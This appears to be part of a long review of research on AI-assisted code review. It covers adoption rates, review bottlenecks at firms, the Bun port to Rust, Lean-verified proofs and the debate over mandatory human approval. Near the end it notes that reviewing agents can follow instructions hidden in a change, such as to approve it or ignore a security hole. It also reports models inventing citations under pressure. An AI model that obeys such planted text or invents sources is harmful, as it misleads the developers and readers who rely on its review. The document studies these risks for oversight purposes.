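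Part of the gap may come from human reviewers' authority. The writer often needs their approval, which is a reason to accept even a doubtful suggestion, whereas an agent is easier to ignore. Human reviewers also wrote out replacement code in only 21% of their conversations, compared with 57% for agents, and may have done so mainly in clear cases. Zhong and colleagues' rates don't adjust for either difference.

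Adoption rate is closer to precision than to recall, so it can mislead anyone who uses it to choose a reviewer. In the earlier example of 1,000 outputs with 100 faulty ones, a reviewer that flags only the ten most obvious faults could have an adoption rate of 100% while missing the other 90. The reviewer that catches 80 faults and raises 90 false alarms would have a rate of about 47% if writers acted on all of its correct flags and none of the false ones.

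An adopted suggestion isn't necessarily a good one either. Zhong and colleagues compared the code before and after each adopted change. Agents' suggestions added 0.24 lines on average, compared with 0.09 for people's. Agents' suggestions also slightly increased the code's complexity, measured by the number of separate paths through it, while people's slightly reduced it. The agents' suggestions may have made the code harder to maintain, but inserting a missing check for invalid input also adds a line and a path, so these figures don't show whether the additions were clutter or useful safeguards.

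### Why developers turn down a comment

Cynthia, Widyasari and colleagues reported much higher success rates in *Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk* (July 2026). They studied 54,713 comments by three agents in 341 Python projects, and counted a comment as resolved if someone on the project had marked its thread resolved on GitHub. By this measure, developers resolved 72.9% of comments from Copilot, 67.2% from Cursor and 54.8% from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent.

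These rates are compatible with the 16.6% because they measure something different. A developer can mark a thread as resolved after fixing the problem in another way, or after deciding to do nothing. Resolution rates also include comments without replacement code. Results vary even between studies that measure resolution, and Cynthia and colleagues cite an earlier one in which 60 to 70% of model-written comments stayed unresolved.

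The ranking of the three agents is also hard to interpret. Among resolved comments, 88% of Cursor's and 89% of Codex's reported something that didn't work, compared with 18% of Copilot's. Copilot's were more often about documentation or alternative approaches. Across the three agents, developers acted on about 74% of comments on how easy the code is to maintain and 67% of comments on what it does. Some of Copilot's lead may therefore come from comments that are easier to accept.

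Developers usually gave no reason for leaving a comment unresolved. Only 1,056 of the 15,652 unresolved comments had a reply. The researchers read 470 of those discussions and sorted them by the developer's response.

| Developer's response | Discussions |
|---|---|
| Accepted the comment but left the thread open | 114 |
| Said the code was intentional | 112 |
| Said the comment was wrong | 67 |
| Disagreed with the comment or questioned it | 39 |
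| Wanted more discussion | 36 |
| Passed the work to an agent or another developer | 31 |
| Postponed the change | 25 |
| Accepted the problem as a trade-off | 19 |
| Said the code already handled the problem | 12 |
| Dismissed the comment as worthless | 11 |
| Other | 4 |

Nearly a quarter of these "unresolved" comments had therefore succeeded. Developers most often rejected a comment because the code was intentional. In one case, an agent reported that an alert was slow to disappear, and the developer replied that it was supposed to stay until the next page load. A reviewer can't tell this from the code unless someone has written it down, and this gap in knowledge caused the false alarm.

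Core developers, the most active fifth in each project, gave this reason in 29% of their discussions, compared with 17% for other developers. The others were more likely to say that the comment was wrong (19% against 11%). This may be because it takes long experience of a project to know which oddities are deliberate. But core developers also have more authority to declare something deliberate, and the researchers classified developers' explanations without testing whether they were right, so some of the 112 comments may have identified real design mistakes.

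Zhong and colleagues found a similar mixture among 383 unadopted agent suggestions that people had answered. Of these, 28.7% were incorrect and would have broken the code or clashed with the project. In another 24.0%, the developer fixed the problem a different way, so the agent had helped even though its suggestion counted as a failure. A further 16.4% were unnecessary or already handled. Most rejected comments get no reply, so neither sample can show how many of all rejected comments were right.

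Developers acted on 75.5% of comments that included replacement code and 64.6% of those that didn't. Length, clarity and type of explanation made much less difference. A statistical model using all these characteristics was barely better than guessing at predicting which comments developers would act on, scoring 0.58 where guessing gives 0.5. Whether a comment was right presumably matters more, but the model couldn't take that into account directly.

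Companies also report their own figures, which use different measures and can't be compared with adoption rates. According to Cynthia and colleagues, Google's engineers reported that developers handled 7.5% of all review comments by using edits that a model had suggested. This figure measures how much of the work of responding to reviewers the model took over, so a low figure doesn't mean that the edits were poor. Cloudflare reported an emergency override rate of 0.6%, which measures how often engineers bypassed its reviewer.

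### Pull requests with no recorded review

Studies of review comments leave out pull requests on which nobody commented. Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues included them in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (May 2026), a study of 33,596 pull requests by coding agents in popular GitHub projects. Of these, 61.4% had no recorded review, and people took part in reviewing only 15.9%.

Much of this apparent lack of oversight reflects which projects the agents were working in. The researchers also compared agents' and people's pull requests within the same projects.

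| Recorded review | Agents' pull requests, all projects studied | Agents' pull requests, same projects | People's pull requests, same projects |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.4% | 28.9% | 34.5% |
| By agents only | 22.7% | 41.0% | 34.7% |
| With at least one person | 15.9% | 30.1% | 30.8% |

Within the same projects, people took part in reviews about equally often whether a person or an agent had written the code, but their comments differed. On agents' pull requests, 25.9% of people's comments were instructions to an agent, such as telling it to fix a failed check, compared with 1.6% on people's pull requests. The remaining comments included short approvals such as "lgtm" ("looks good to me"), which Duma and colleagues put in the same category as detailed criticism.

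Code merged without comments may still have been read, since a maintainer who reads every line and approves the change silently can leave the same record in this study as one who merges it unread. The comparison also doesn't adjust for the size or difficulty of the changes.

Some pull requests may have no comments because a maintainer looked at them briefly and decided they weren't worth reviewing yet. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) reports an October 2026 survey of 239 developers with review experience on what would make them postpone or skip an AI-written pull request. About 65% chose a vague or generic description, and 51% chose each of two other problems: a very large change not broken into parts, and missing tests for a change in behaviour. Only 8% said they would try to review every pull request fairly regardless of these problems.

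Rahman and colleagues argue that AI makes code easier to write but leaves someone else to establish that it is acceptable. If the person submitting the code hasn't explained it, tested it or agreed to maintain it, the reviewer has to do this work. They call the missing work "reviewability debt". Many respondents reported having more pull requests to review and said they now asked for this work in advance. For example, before starting a review, 42% wanted evidence that a known person would maintain the code.

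The survey also asked how likely respondents were to accept changes without further explanation if the automatic tests passed. For code reorganized with no intended change in behaviour, 52% said they would probably accept a person's version, but only 20% an AI-written one. The figures were 85% and 67% for documentation, and 8% and 5% for security-sensitive code.

These differences probably overstate the effect of AI authorship. The question about AI-written changes always came second and was specifically about additional *human* explanation. The answers are also stated intentions rather than observed behavior. In Duma and colleagues' records, people took part in reviews of agents' changes at almost the same rate as in reviews of people's changes, although the records can't show how much explanation they demanded.

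### Review time in 655 firms

Open-source maintainers can ignore a stranger's pull request, but a firm's employees usually have to deal with a colleague's. In *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, a working paper not yet peer-reviewed, Harvard economists Fiona Chen and James Stratton used data from Jellyfish, a company whose software measures the work of engineering teams, to study firms. The November 2026 revision covers 720,542 engineers at 655 firms, according to Woodruff's *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News* (2026).

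The results changed between the October version, which used data up to March 2026, and the November revision, which used data up to August. The figures below are the estimated effects of adopting coding agents.

| Measure | October version | November revision |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | +30% | +44% |
| Pull requests | +23% | +35.7% |
| Time in review | +49%, until merging | +56.1%, until approval |
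| Comments per pull request | +35% | +38.6% |
| Completed work | No significant change | +13.7%, borderline |

Hale (2026), in *AI agents are great at writing new code*, reports that in the October version, the average time from submitting a pull request to merging it rose from 7.03 to 10.48 days. Completed work means tasks and features that firms had marked as finished in software such as Jira. The borderline increase in completed work in the revision suggests that firms may now be finishing somewhat more, though much less than the increase in code would imply.

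In a simple before-and-after comparison, other changes at a firm, such as hiring many new engineers in the same year, could look like effects of AI. Chen and Stratton therefore used a method called *difference-in-differences*, which compares firms that adopted agents at different times. They dated each firm's adoption from records of AI use and activity on GitHub, according to TecnoAndroid's *Agenti AI di programmazione, Harvard*. Their earlier post, *Does AI Assistance Mean Engineers Are Doing Less Coding Work?*, dated adoption from the start of a firm's business licence for Copilot or Cursor.

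Suppose firm A adopts agents in January and firm B adopts them in July. Between autumn and spring, the average review time rises from 7 to 11 days at A and from 7 to 8 days at B. B didn't have agents yet, so its extra day reflects whatever else was happening in the industry. The estimated effect at A is the difference between the two increases, 4 − 1 = 3 days. The full analysis combines many comparisons of this kind.

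The estimate is right only if review times at A and B would have changed by the same amount without agents. That assumption could be wrong if firms adopt agents just as they start an ambitious project, which would itself produce more code and slower reviews. The latest months also have few firms left for comparison, because 95% of the firms had adopted agents by March 2026, as Infobae's *Aumenta el reemplazo de programadores y desarrolladores de software* (2026) reports.

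Woodruff, a software engineer, takes the slower reviews as a sign that human review is working. He had argued that teams overwhelmed by AI-written code mostly approve it without proper checks, but he withdrew this claim after reading the paper. Reviewers wrote more comments on each change and, in the October version, sent back nearly twice the share of pull requests for corrections. These results are hard to reconcile with a general shift to automatic approval.

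But reviews were slower partly because changes waited about 60% longer before a reviewer started, so the slowdown isn't all due to more careful reading. Reviewers may also send back more changes because the code is worse, in which case they could be working harder and still letting more errors through. And firms that pay for detailed measurements of their engineering may be more disciplined than most.

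Automated reviewers hadn't removed the bottleneck. About 80% of the firms used some form of AI review by March 2026, but Infobae reports that AI agents wrote only 23% of review comments. In the revision, labour spent on writing code fell by an estimated 22.7% and labour spent on review rose by 43.4%. Reassigning people helps only up to a point, because 82.8% of reviews came from someone who already knew the code. A firm can move a programmer to review in a day, but the programmer needs much longer to learn why an unfamiliar system works as it does.

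Chen and Stratton also projected that software output would rise by 57.8% by 2031 if review continues at its present speed, and by 341.4% if review speeds up as much as coding has. A five-year projection is very uncertain, but the difference shows why firms will want to automate more of the review. Woodruff worries that they will do it by raising the threshold for automatic approval, which would shorten review times as effectively as better tools would.

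Demirer, Musolff and Yang's *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, a study of individual developers, also found that finished software increased less than code did. It used data on more than 100,000 GitHub developers and matched them to similar developers for comparison. Together, successive AI tools increased coding activity by 180%, but the number of projects by only 50% and releases by 30%. Slow review is one possible explanation, but deciding what to build and testing it with customers also take time.

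### Looking for the errors that reviewers missed

When a reviewer misses an error, the pull request looks the same as one with no errors. The error becomes visible only if it later causes a problem, so researchers look for signs such as *reverts*, in which a project undoes a merged change.

A July 2026 study by He and colleagues followed 802 developers whose pull requests rose to 2.09 times their baseline, while the shares merged and reverted stayed flat. This is fairly reassuring about the average change, but when pull requests double and those shares stay the same, the project also has roughly twice as many reverted changes to deal with.

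An average can also hide large differences between agents. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026) compared five coding agents and found that the odds of a revert ranged from 0.50 to 1.31 times the same baseline. If a project reverted 2% of baseline changes, it would revert about 1% of changes from the agent with the lowest odds and 2.6% from the agent with the highest. The agents may have received different tasks, so the study doesn't show that switching agents would reduce reverts by that much.

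Chen and Stratton found no significant change in bug reports per developer after firms adopted agents. Since each firm was producing more code, this could mean that there were fewer bugs per line, or that users hadn't found the bugs yet. The data didn't include outages, but in one of the researchers' 21 interviews, an engineer said that AI-generated changes had caused outages at their company, which now requires a senior engineer to approve such code.

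Reverts and bug reports both undercount the errors that reviewers miss. Developers often fix a bug with a new change instead of reverting the original one. A security hole may go unnoticed for years, and an unneeded feature that works properly may never produce a bug report. A firm could learn more by tracing each bug fix to the pull request that introduced the bug and checking whether any reviewer had commented on the faulty lines. To estimate how many errors remain unnoticed, it would still need someone who knows the project to re-examine a random sample of approved changes.

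## Surveys, cases and the dispute over mandatory human approval

Project records show what reviewers did, but not how well they understood the code they approved. LeadDev, a publisher for engineering managers, asked 377 engineers and engineering leaders in the United States and Europe about this, and 325 completed the survey. CodeRabbit, which sells an automated code reviewer, sponsored the survey. Kerner (2026) reports the results in *Nearly half of surveyed engineers and leaders say the AI agents that...*.

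| Respondents' answer | Share |
|---|---|
| Developers still manually review most or all AI-generated code before merging it | 82% |
| The organization relies on coding agents to review code that those agents wrote | 47% |
| Review capacity is the biggest bottleneck in delivering software | 45% |
| Very confident of understanding AI-generated changes as thoroughly as human-written ones | 26% |
| Reviewers regularly have enough context to judge a change's effects on the wider system | 18% |
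| The organization has clear, consistently applied standards for reviewing AI-generated code | 14% |

Most of these teams still read AI-written code, but often without fully understanding it. On another question, 58% said they understood the intent of a change but not every detail, and 11% said they mostly checked that the code ran and passed its tests.

If the same people answered both questions, at least 29% of them (47 + 82 − 100) reported both that agents review their own code and that people read most or all of it. The 47% doesn't mean that nearly half of these organizations let agents approve their own work unsupervised.

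If the 325 people were a random sample, the 45% would be within about five points of the true figure. But people choose whether to answer a survey like this, and those struggling with review have more reason to answer. If they were twice as likely to respond as everyone else, a true share of 29% would appear as 45%. The sponsor also benefits if managers believe that review is a bottleneck. The survey is therefore good evidence that these practices and worries exist, but poor evidence of how common they are across the industry.

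Other surveys have similar findings, including an earlier one that LeadDev described in *Use of AI has us creating more code than we can review* (2026), but they can share the same bias. Sonar's *Results from the 2026 State of Code Developer Survey are here!* describes more than 1,100 responses, some from the vendor's own user community. The longer review times in Chen and Stratton's data are better evidence of a bottleneck because they come from firms' records.

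### An explanation built from 3,100 opinions

In *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026) looked for explanations in developers' public writing. They collected 38,709 articles and Reddit threads, removed the irrelevant and older ones, and took a random sample of 3,100 from the rest. A language model labelled passages by topic and attached a quotation to each label. The researchers then used the labels to build, largely by hand, a causal diagram of 26 factors and 67 relationships between them.

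One overworked reviewer illustrates much of the diagram. Agents produce more changes, so she skims each one. The code looks tidy and professional, which makes her even less wary. If something seems odd, she has nobody to ask, because no person made that choice. She has to guess the intent before she can check the code against it. Because she only skims, she doesn't learn how the code works, which makes her a worse reviewer of the next change. Agarwal and colleagues call this growing gap in understanding *comprehension debt*.

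The developers disagreed about whether fully automated review makes code better or worse. Some said it caught real defects, while others said it missed the serious ones and created false confidence. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that the outcome depends on the reviewers' expertise and how the team organizes its reviews.

They present the diagram as a theory to be tested. It records what people believe, and repeating a popular explanation adds no evidence for it. Vendors wrote some of the articles, and language models may have written others.

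The researchers turned to these opinions because their GitHub data was hard to interpret. The share of merged agent pull requests that no person had reviewed fell from over 50% in mid-2025 to near the rate for people's pull requests, about 14%, by early 2026. But for 40.1% of agents' pull requests, the only person who examined them was the developer who had set the agent to work. Agents' code gets more independent review than people's code if that developer counts as an independent reviewer, but less if the developer counts as the author.

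### Porting half a million lines in 11 days

Some changes are too large for any reviewer to read every line in a reasonable time. Bun, a program that runs JavaScript outside a web browser, had 535,496 lines of code in Zig, a language in which programmers manage memory themselves. Memory errors kept causing leaks and crashes, and the compiler for another language, Rust, rejects many such errors. In May 2026, Bun's creator, Sumner, used up to 64 instances of Claude at a time to translate the whole program into Rust in 11 days. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how he did it. Sumner works for Anthropic, which makes Claude and bought Bun in December 2025, so he is not a neutral witness.

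The port added just over a million lines. At 500 lines an hour, one person would need about a year of full-time work to read them once.

Sumner relied most on the team's existing tests. These were written in TypeScript, so they could run against both versions of Bun. On one Linux system, the suite made 1,386,826 checks of the program's behaviour. He merged the port only after every test had passed on all six platforms and he had confirmed that the tests were really running.

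At least two other instances of Claude also reviewed each piece of work. They didn't see the writer's reasoning and were instructed to assume the code was wrong. In one case, the new code passed a block of memory to a library that would free it later, but Rust would already have freed it by then. The code compiled and looked plausible, but a reviewer caught the error.

Sumner read a lot of the old and new code side by side and checked that the reviewers were catching real differences. He was therefore auditing the review process as much as the code. When he saw the same kind of mistake repeatedly, he changed the instructions instead of fixing each case by hand.

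The port introduced 19 known regressions (things that had worked before and no longer did), and the team has fixed them all. Several came from code that looked the same in both languages but behaved differently. Zig's `assert`, for example, always runs the code inside its brackets, but the Rust version used `debug_assert!`, which the compiler leaves out of release builds. A necessary step therefore ran in the developers' version but not in the one for users. Another regression came from a placeholder value that nobody had replaced, which cut the number of long file names Bun could store from 8.4 million to 270,272, too few for some real projects.

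The port was an unusually good case for automated review. Unlike with a new feature, an existing program already defined what the new code should do, so a reviewer could check almost any question against it.

The count of 19 also leaves out any regressions that nobody has found. The port is widely used, so common faults are likely to surface. Willison (2026) found the names of 563 Rust source files inside Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, which runs on Bun. Faults that appear only in rare situations could take much longer to find.

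### What a machine-checked proof settles

Mathematics allows a stronger check than testing. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts written by an unreleased model, which it had given about 4,000 problems, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* reports that about 42% of the main results came with a proof in Lean.

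Lean is a programming language in which people or models can write definitions, theorems and proofs precisely enough for a computer to check every step. If the check succeeds, the theorem follows from its definitions and Lean's basic axioms, so the reviewer doesn't need to trust the writer or even follow the proof. Tests run a program on a limited number of inputs, but a proof covers every case the theorem describes.

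The reviewer needs to check that the theorem in Lean matches what the mathematician meant. The twin prime conjecture, for example, is that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by 2. Someone might write this in Lean as "there are infinitely many pairs of different primes *p* and *q* with *p* − *q* ≤ 2". But when a subtraction of natural numbers would go below zero, Lean gives zero. In Lean, 3 − 101 is therefore 0, and 3 forms such a pair with every larger prime. Lean would accept a very short proof of this statement, but the proof would not establish anything about twin primes.

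A Lean proof may also differ from the argument in the paper it accompanies. In September, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up*, a team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge found that the Lean proof didn't match the written one. Hansen thinks the Lean code does contain a solution, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. If so, the result holds, but Lean hasn't checked the argument in the paper.

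Lean also can't show whether a result is new or important. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, looked at 30 of the manuscripts in his field, number theory. He considered only seven notable and found only one with a Lean proof, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026).

More than half of the main results had no Lean proof, and OpenAI warned that some of these might contain errors. The day after the release, it withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error that invalidated an argument in one and a construction the other two relied on. It also revised 14 others. According to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*, OpenAI says it found the problems in an internal audit, but Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) credits outside experts.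 Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be right or fixable, but some of the proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones.

OpenAI calls the manuscripts raw research data, which is a fair warning but leaves much of the checking to mathematicians who didn't ask for the work. Alex Townsend of Cornell thinks the company should have announced the Lean-verified manuscripts first. That order seems sensible, because readers of those papers could concentrate on the statements, the explanations and their importance.

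### A report with invented sources

A program can check whether the sources cited in a text exist, even though most prose can't be checked as thoroughly as a proof. In July 2025, an Australian government department published a report by the consulting firm Deloitte on automated penalties in the welfare system. The report cited research that didn't exist and included an invented quotation from a court judgment, as the Associated Press reported that October. Neither Deloitte nor the department had caught these errors before publication. Deloitte later disclosed that it had used a language model to prepare the report, and agreed to repay part of its A$440,000 fee. It didn't say whether the model had invented the sources, although this is the most likely explanation.

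Chris Rudge, who researches health and welfare law at the University of Sydney, noticed the problem because the report credited a law professor at his university with a book he had never heard of, on a subject outside her field. Most readers couldn't have spotted this, because a false reference looks real to anyone who doesn't know the literature.

However, an assistant or a program could have caught these errors without Rudge's knowledge by looking up every reference in a library catalogue and searching the judgment for the quoted words. Checking whether a real source supports the claim attached to it is harder, because it requires reading the source.

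In *Paper Pilot*, Jha, Chaudhary and Kulkarni (2026) used this kind of lookup to test two commercial models. Under pressure to cite widely, the models invented up to 25% of their citations. When told to use only approved evidence, they invented none and marked where a source was missing. Jha and colleagues propose a writing system in which a person must give approval at eight points. But the improvement came from stricter instructions to the models, so the test isn't evidence that the human approvals help.

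### The argument against mandatory approval

Martin Monperrus, a software researcher at KTH in Stockholm, thinks teams should stop requiring a person to approve most code changes. *The End of Code Review* (Monperrus, 2026) bases this argument on earlier studies and presents no new experiment. The argument depends on four main premises.

**Agents can do everything that review is for.** Monperrus lists four purposes of review: finding defects, enforcing style, spreading knowledge and keeping the team aware of changes. As evidence of agents' ability, he cites SWE-bench, a benchmark of real problems from open-source projects, on which the best agents solved more than 70% of tasks by late 2025. But these tasks measure whether an agent can write a fix that passes the project's tests, not whether it can find the fault in someone else's change. He also cites studies in which models' review comments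 were comparable to people's. He suggests that agents spread knowledge by writing explanations of each change, but gives no separate argument that they can keep a team aware of changes.

**Human review of agents' code provides little assurance.** The code looks right and passes its tests, so people approve it without checking it properly. Monperrus supports this with a 2015 paper, which predates coding agents. More recent evidence is mixed. Many surveyed developers admit gaps in their understanding, but at the firms Chen and Stratton studied, reviewers wrote more comments per pull request after the firms began using agents.

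**Human review can't keep up.** Agents let each developer produce more code, while the time available for review grows much more slowly. This premise has the best support, since review times in firms' records have grown longer.

Monperrus says that human review of routine changes already costs more than it is worth. As agents improve, they leave fewer defects for people to find, but a person's time costs as much as before. He estimates that review takes 10 to 15% of developers' working hours in large organizations, but gives no figure for the benefit.

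The last premise depends on which defects the agents leave behind. Suppose a person's review of a change costs $50, and one review in 100 catches a fault that would have cost $10,000, so each review is worth $100 on average. If an agent has already caught nine in ten of these faults, the review is worth only $10. But if the remaining faults are the most expensive ones, at $100,000 each, the review is worth $100 again.

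Monperrus concludes that an independent agent should approve most changes. He would keep human approval for high-risk changes, new architecture, regulated code, and changes that depend on requirements no agent can access. The last exception is much broader than it sounds, because an agent that doesn't know about a requirement usually can't tell that it is missing one. Someone who does know about the requirement has to notice the change and ask for a review.

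### Intent, accountability, understanding and shared errors

People's knowledge of what a change is meant to do is a strong reason to keep them involved. Monperrus expects developers to write requirements precisely enough for agents to follow, but developers can write down only what they think of in advance. A colleague reading the finished change may recognize a problem that nobody anticipated, but must know the project to do so. Only 18% of LeadDev's respondents said that reviewers regularly had enough context to judge a change's wider effects. This reason therefore supports review by someone who knows the project, but does not justify a rule that accepts approval from anyone.

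Accountability is a weaker reason for a person to read every change. LeadDev asked survey respondents who is responsible if one agent writes code, another reviews it and an automated system merges it, and 48% named the person who requested the change, while 14% named the person who approved it. A firm can therefore hold someone responsible without requiring them to read every line. In *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, OpenAI took responsibility for the correctness of an earlier set of results and credited the mathematical arguments to its model. Its staff had helped formalize those proofs in Lean, so they had good grounds for accepting responsibility. Naming a responsible person helps catch errors only if that person has a way to check the work.

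Shared understanding would matter even if agents found every bug, because people may have to repair or extend the code later. Monperrus acknowledges that teams could lose the informal conversations through which they learn about a system, and suggests pair programming and mentoring instead. These could work, but a firm that gives up review to save time may not want to spend it on mentoring. On the other hand, a reviewer who approves a change after a quick look doesn't learn much about it either.

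To reduce missed errors, Monperrus proposes having several agents, possibly based on different models, review a change and requiring them all to agree. The benchmark tests suggested that this would help much less with mistakes that models share than with chance oversights. A person can catch errors that the models all miss, especially if they know something about the project that isn't in the files.

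Unlike human reviewers, reviewing agents can also follow instructions that someone has hidden in a proposed change, such as to approve it or ignore a security hole. Monperrus says researchers have no complete defence against this. The same hidden text might fool several agents at once, especially if they run on the same model.

### Human review by risk

Many developers take a position between requiring human approval for every change and dropping it for most. In *Agentic Code Review*, Osmani (2026) argues that the right amount of review depends on how much damage a failure would do, how long the code will be in use, and how many people need to understand it. A programmer working alone on a prototype can rely mostly on tests, while a team maintaining an old payment system needs much more human review.

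CodeRabbit uses a version of this approach for its own code. Its chief executive, Harjot Gill, told Kerner that most of its low-risk changes ship without human review. He would have an engineer responsible for the area review any changes to payments, access rights, database structure and shared interfaces. The company also tracks the defects each engineer introduces. If an engineer ships risky changes without asking for a review, a person has to review that engineer's changes until their record improves.

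In practice, this is close to Monperrus's proposal, which also keeps human approval for high-risk changes. The remaining disagreement is mainly about how many changes count as high-risk and what happens to unclassified changes. Classification is also difficult, and in the LeadDev survey, 68% said reviewers didn't consistently know which changes needed closer attention. Rules based on file location would catch a change to the payment code, but probably not one like Bun's placeholder, a single number in code for storing file names.

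### Which claims researchers could test

Much of the dispute is about facts that researchers could measure.

| Claim | Kind of claim | Evidence that would help |
|---|---|---|
| Agents find the faults that people would have found | Empirical | People who know the project re-examine a random sample of changes that agents approved |
| People approve agents' code without checking it properly | Empirical | Researchers plant faults in agents' changes and count how many the reviewers catch |
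| People can't review code as fast as agents write it | Empirical | Firms' records of review times, which already support it |
| Written requirements can replace a reviewer's knowledge | Empirical | Engineers trace later faults to requirements that nobody wrote down |
| Teams can understand their code without reviewing it | Empirical | Researchers compare how well teams with and without human review repair their own systems |
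| Human review costs more than it is worth | Partly empirical | Faults found per hour of review, and a judgement of how bad each would have been |
| A named person must answer for every change | Legal or ethical | None could settle it alone |

A firm could test several of these claims together by randomly assigning routine changes to approval by an agent alone or by an agent and a person, then counting the faults that reach users. If human review cut the share of faulty changes from 2% to 1%, the firm would need about 4,600 changes, split evenly between the two groups, for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Cloudflare's system reviewed ten times that many in a month. But few firms are ready to run such a test, since only 22% of LeadDev's respondents said their organizations tracked the defects that reached users.
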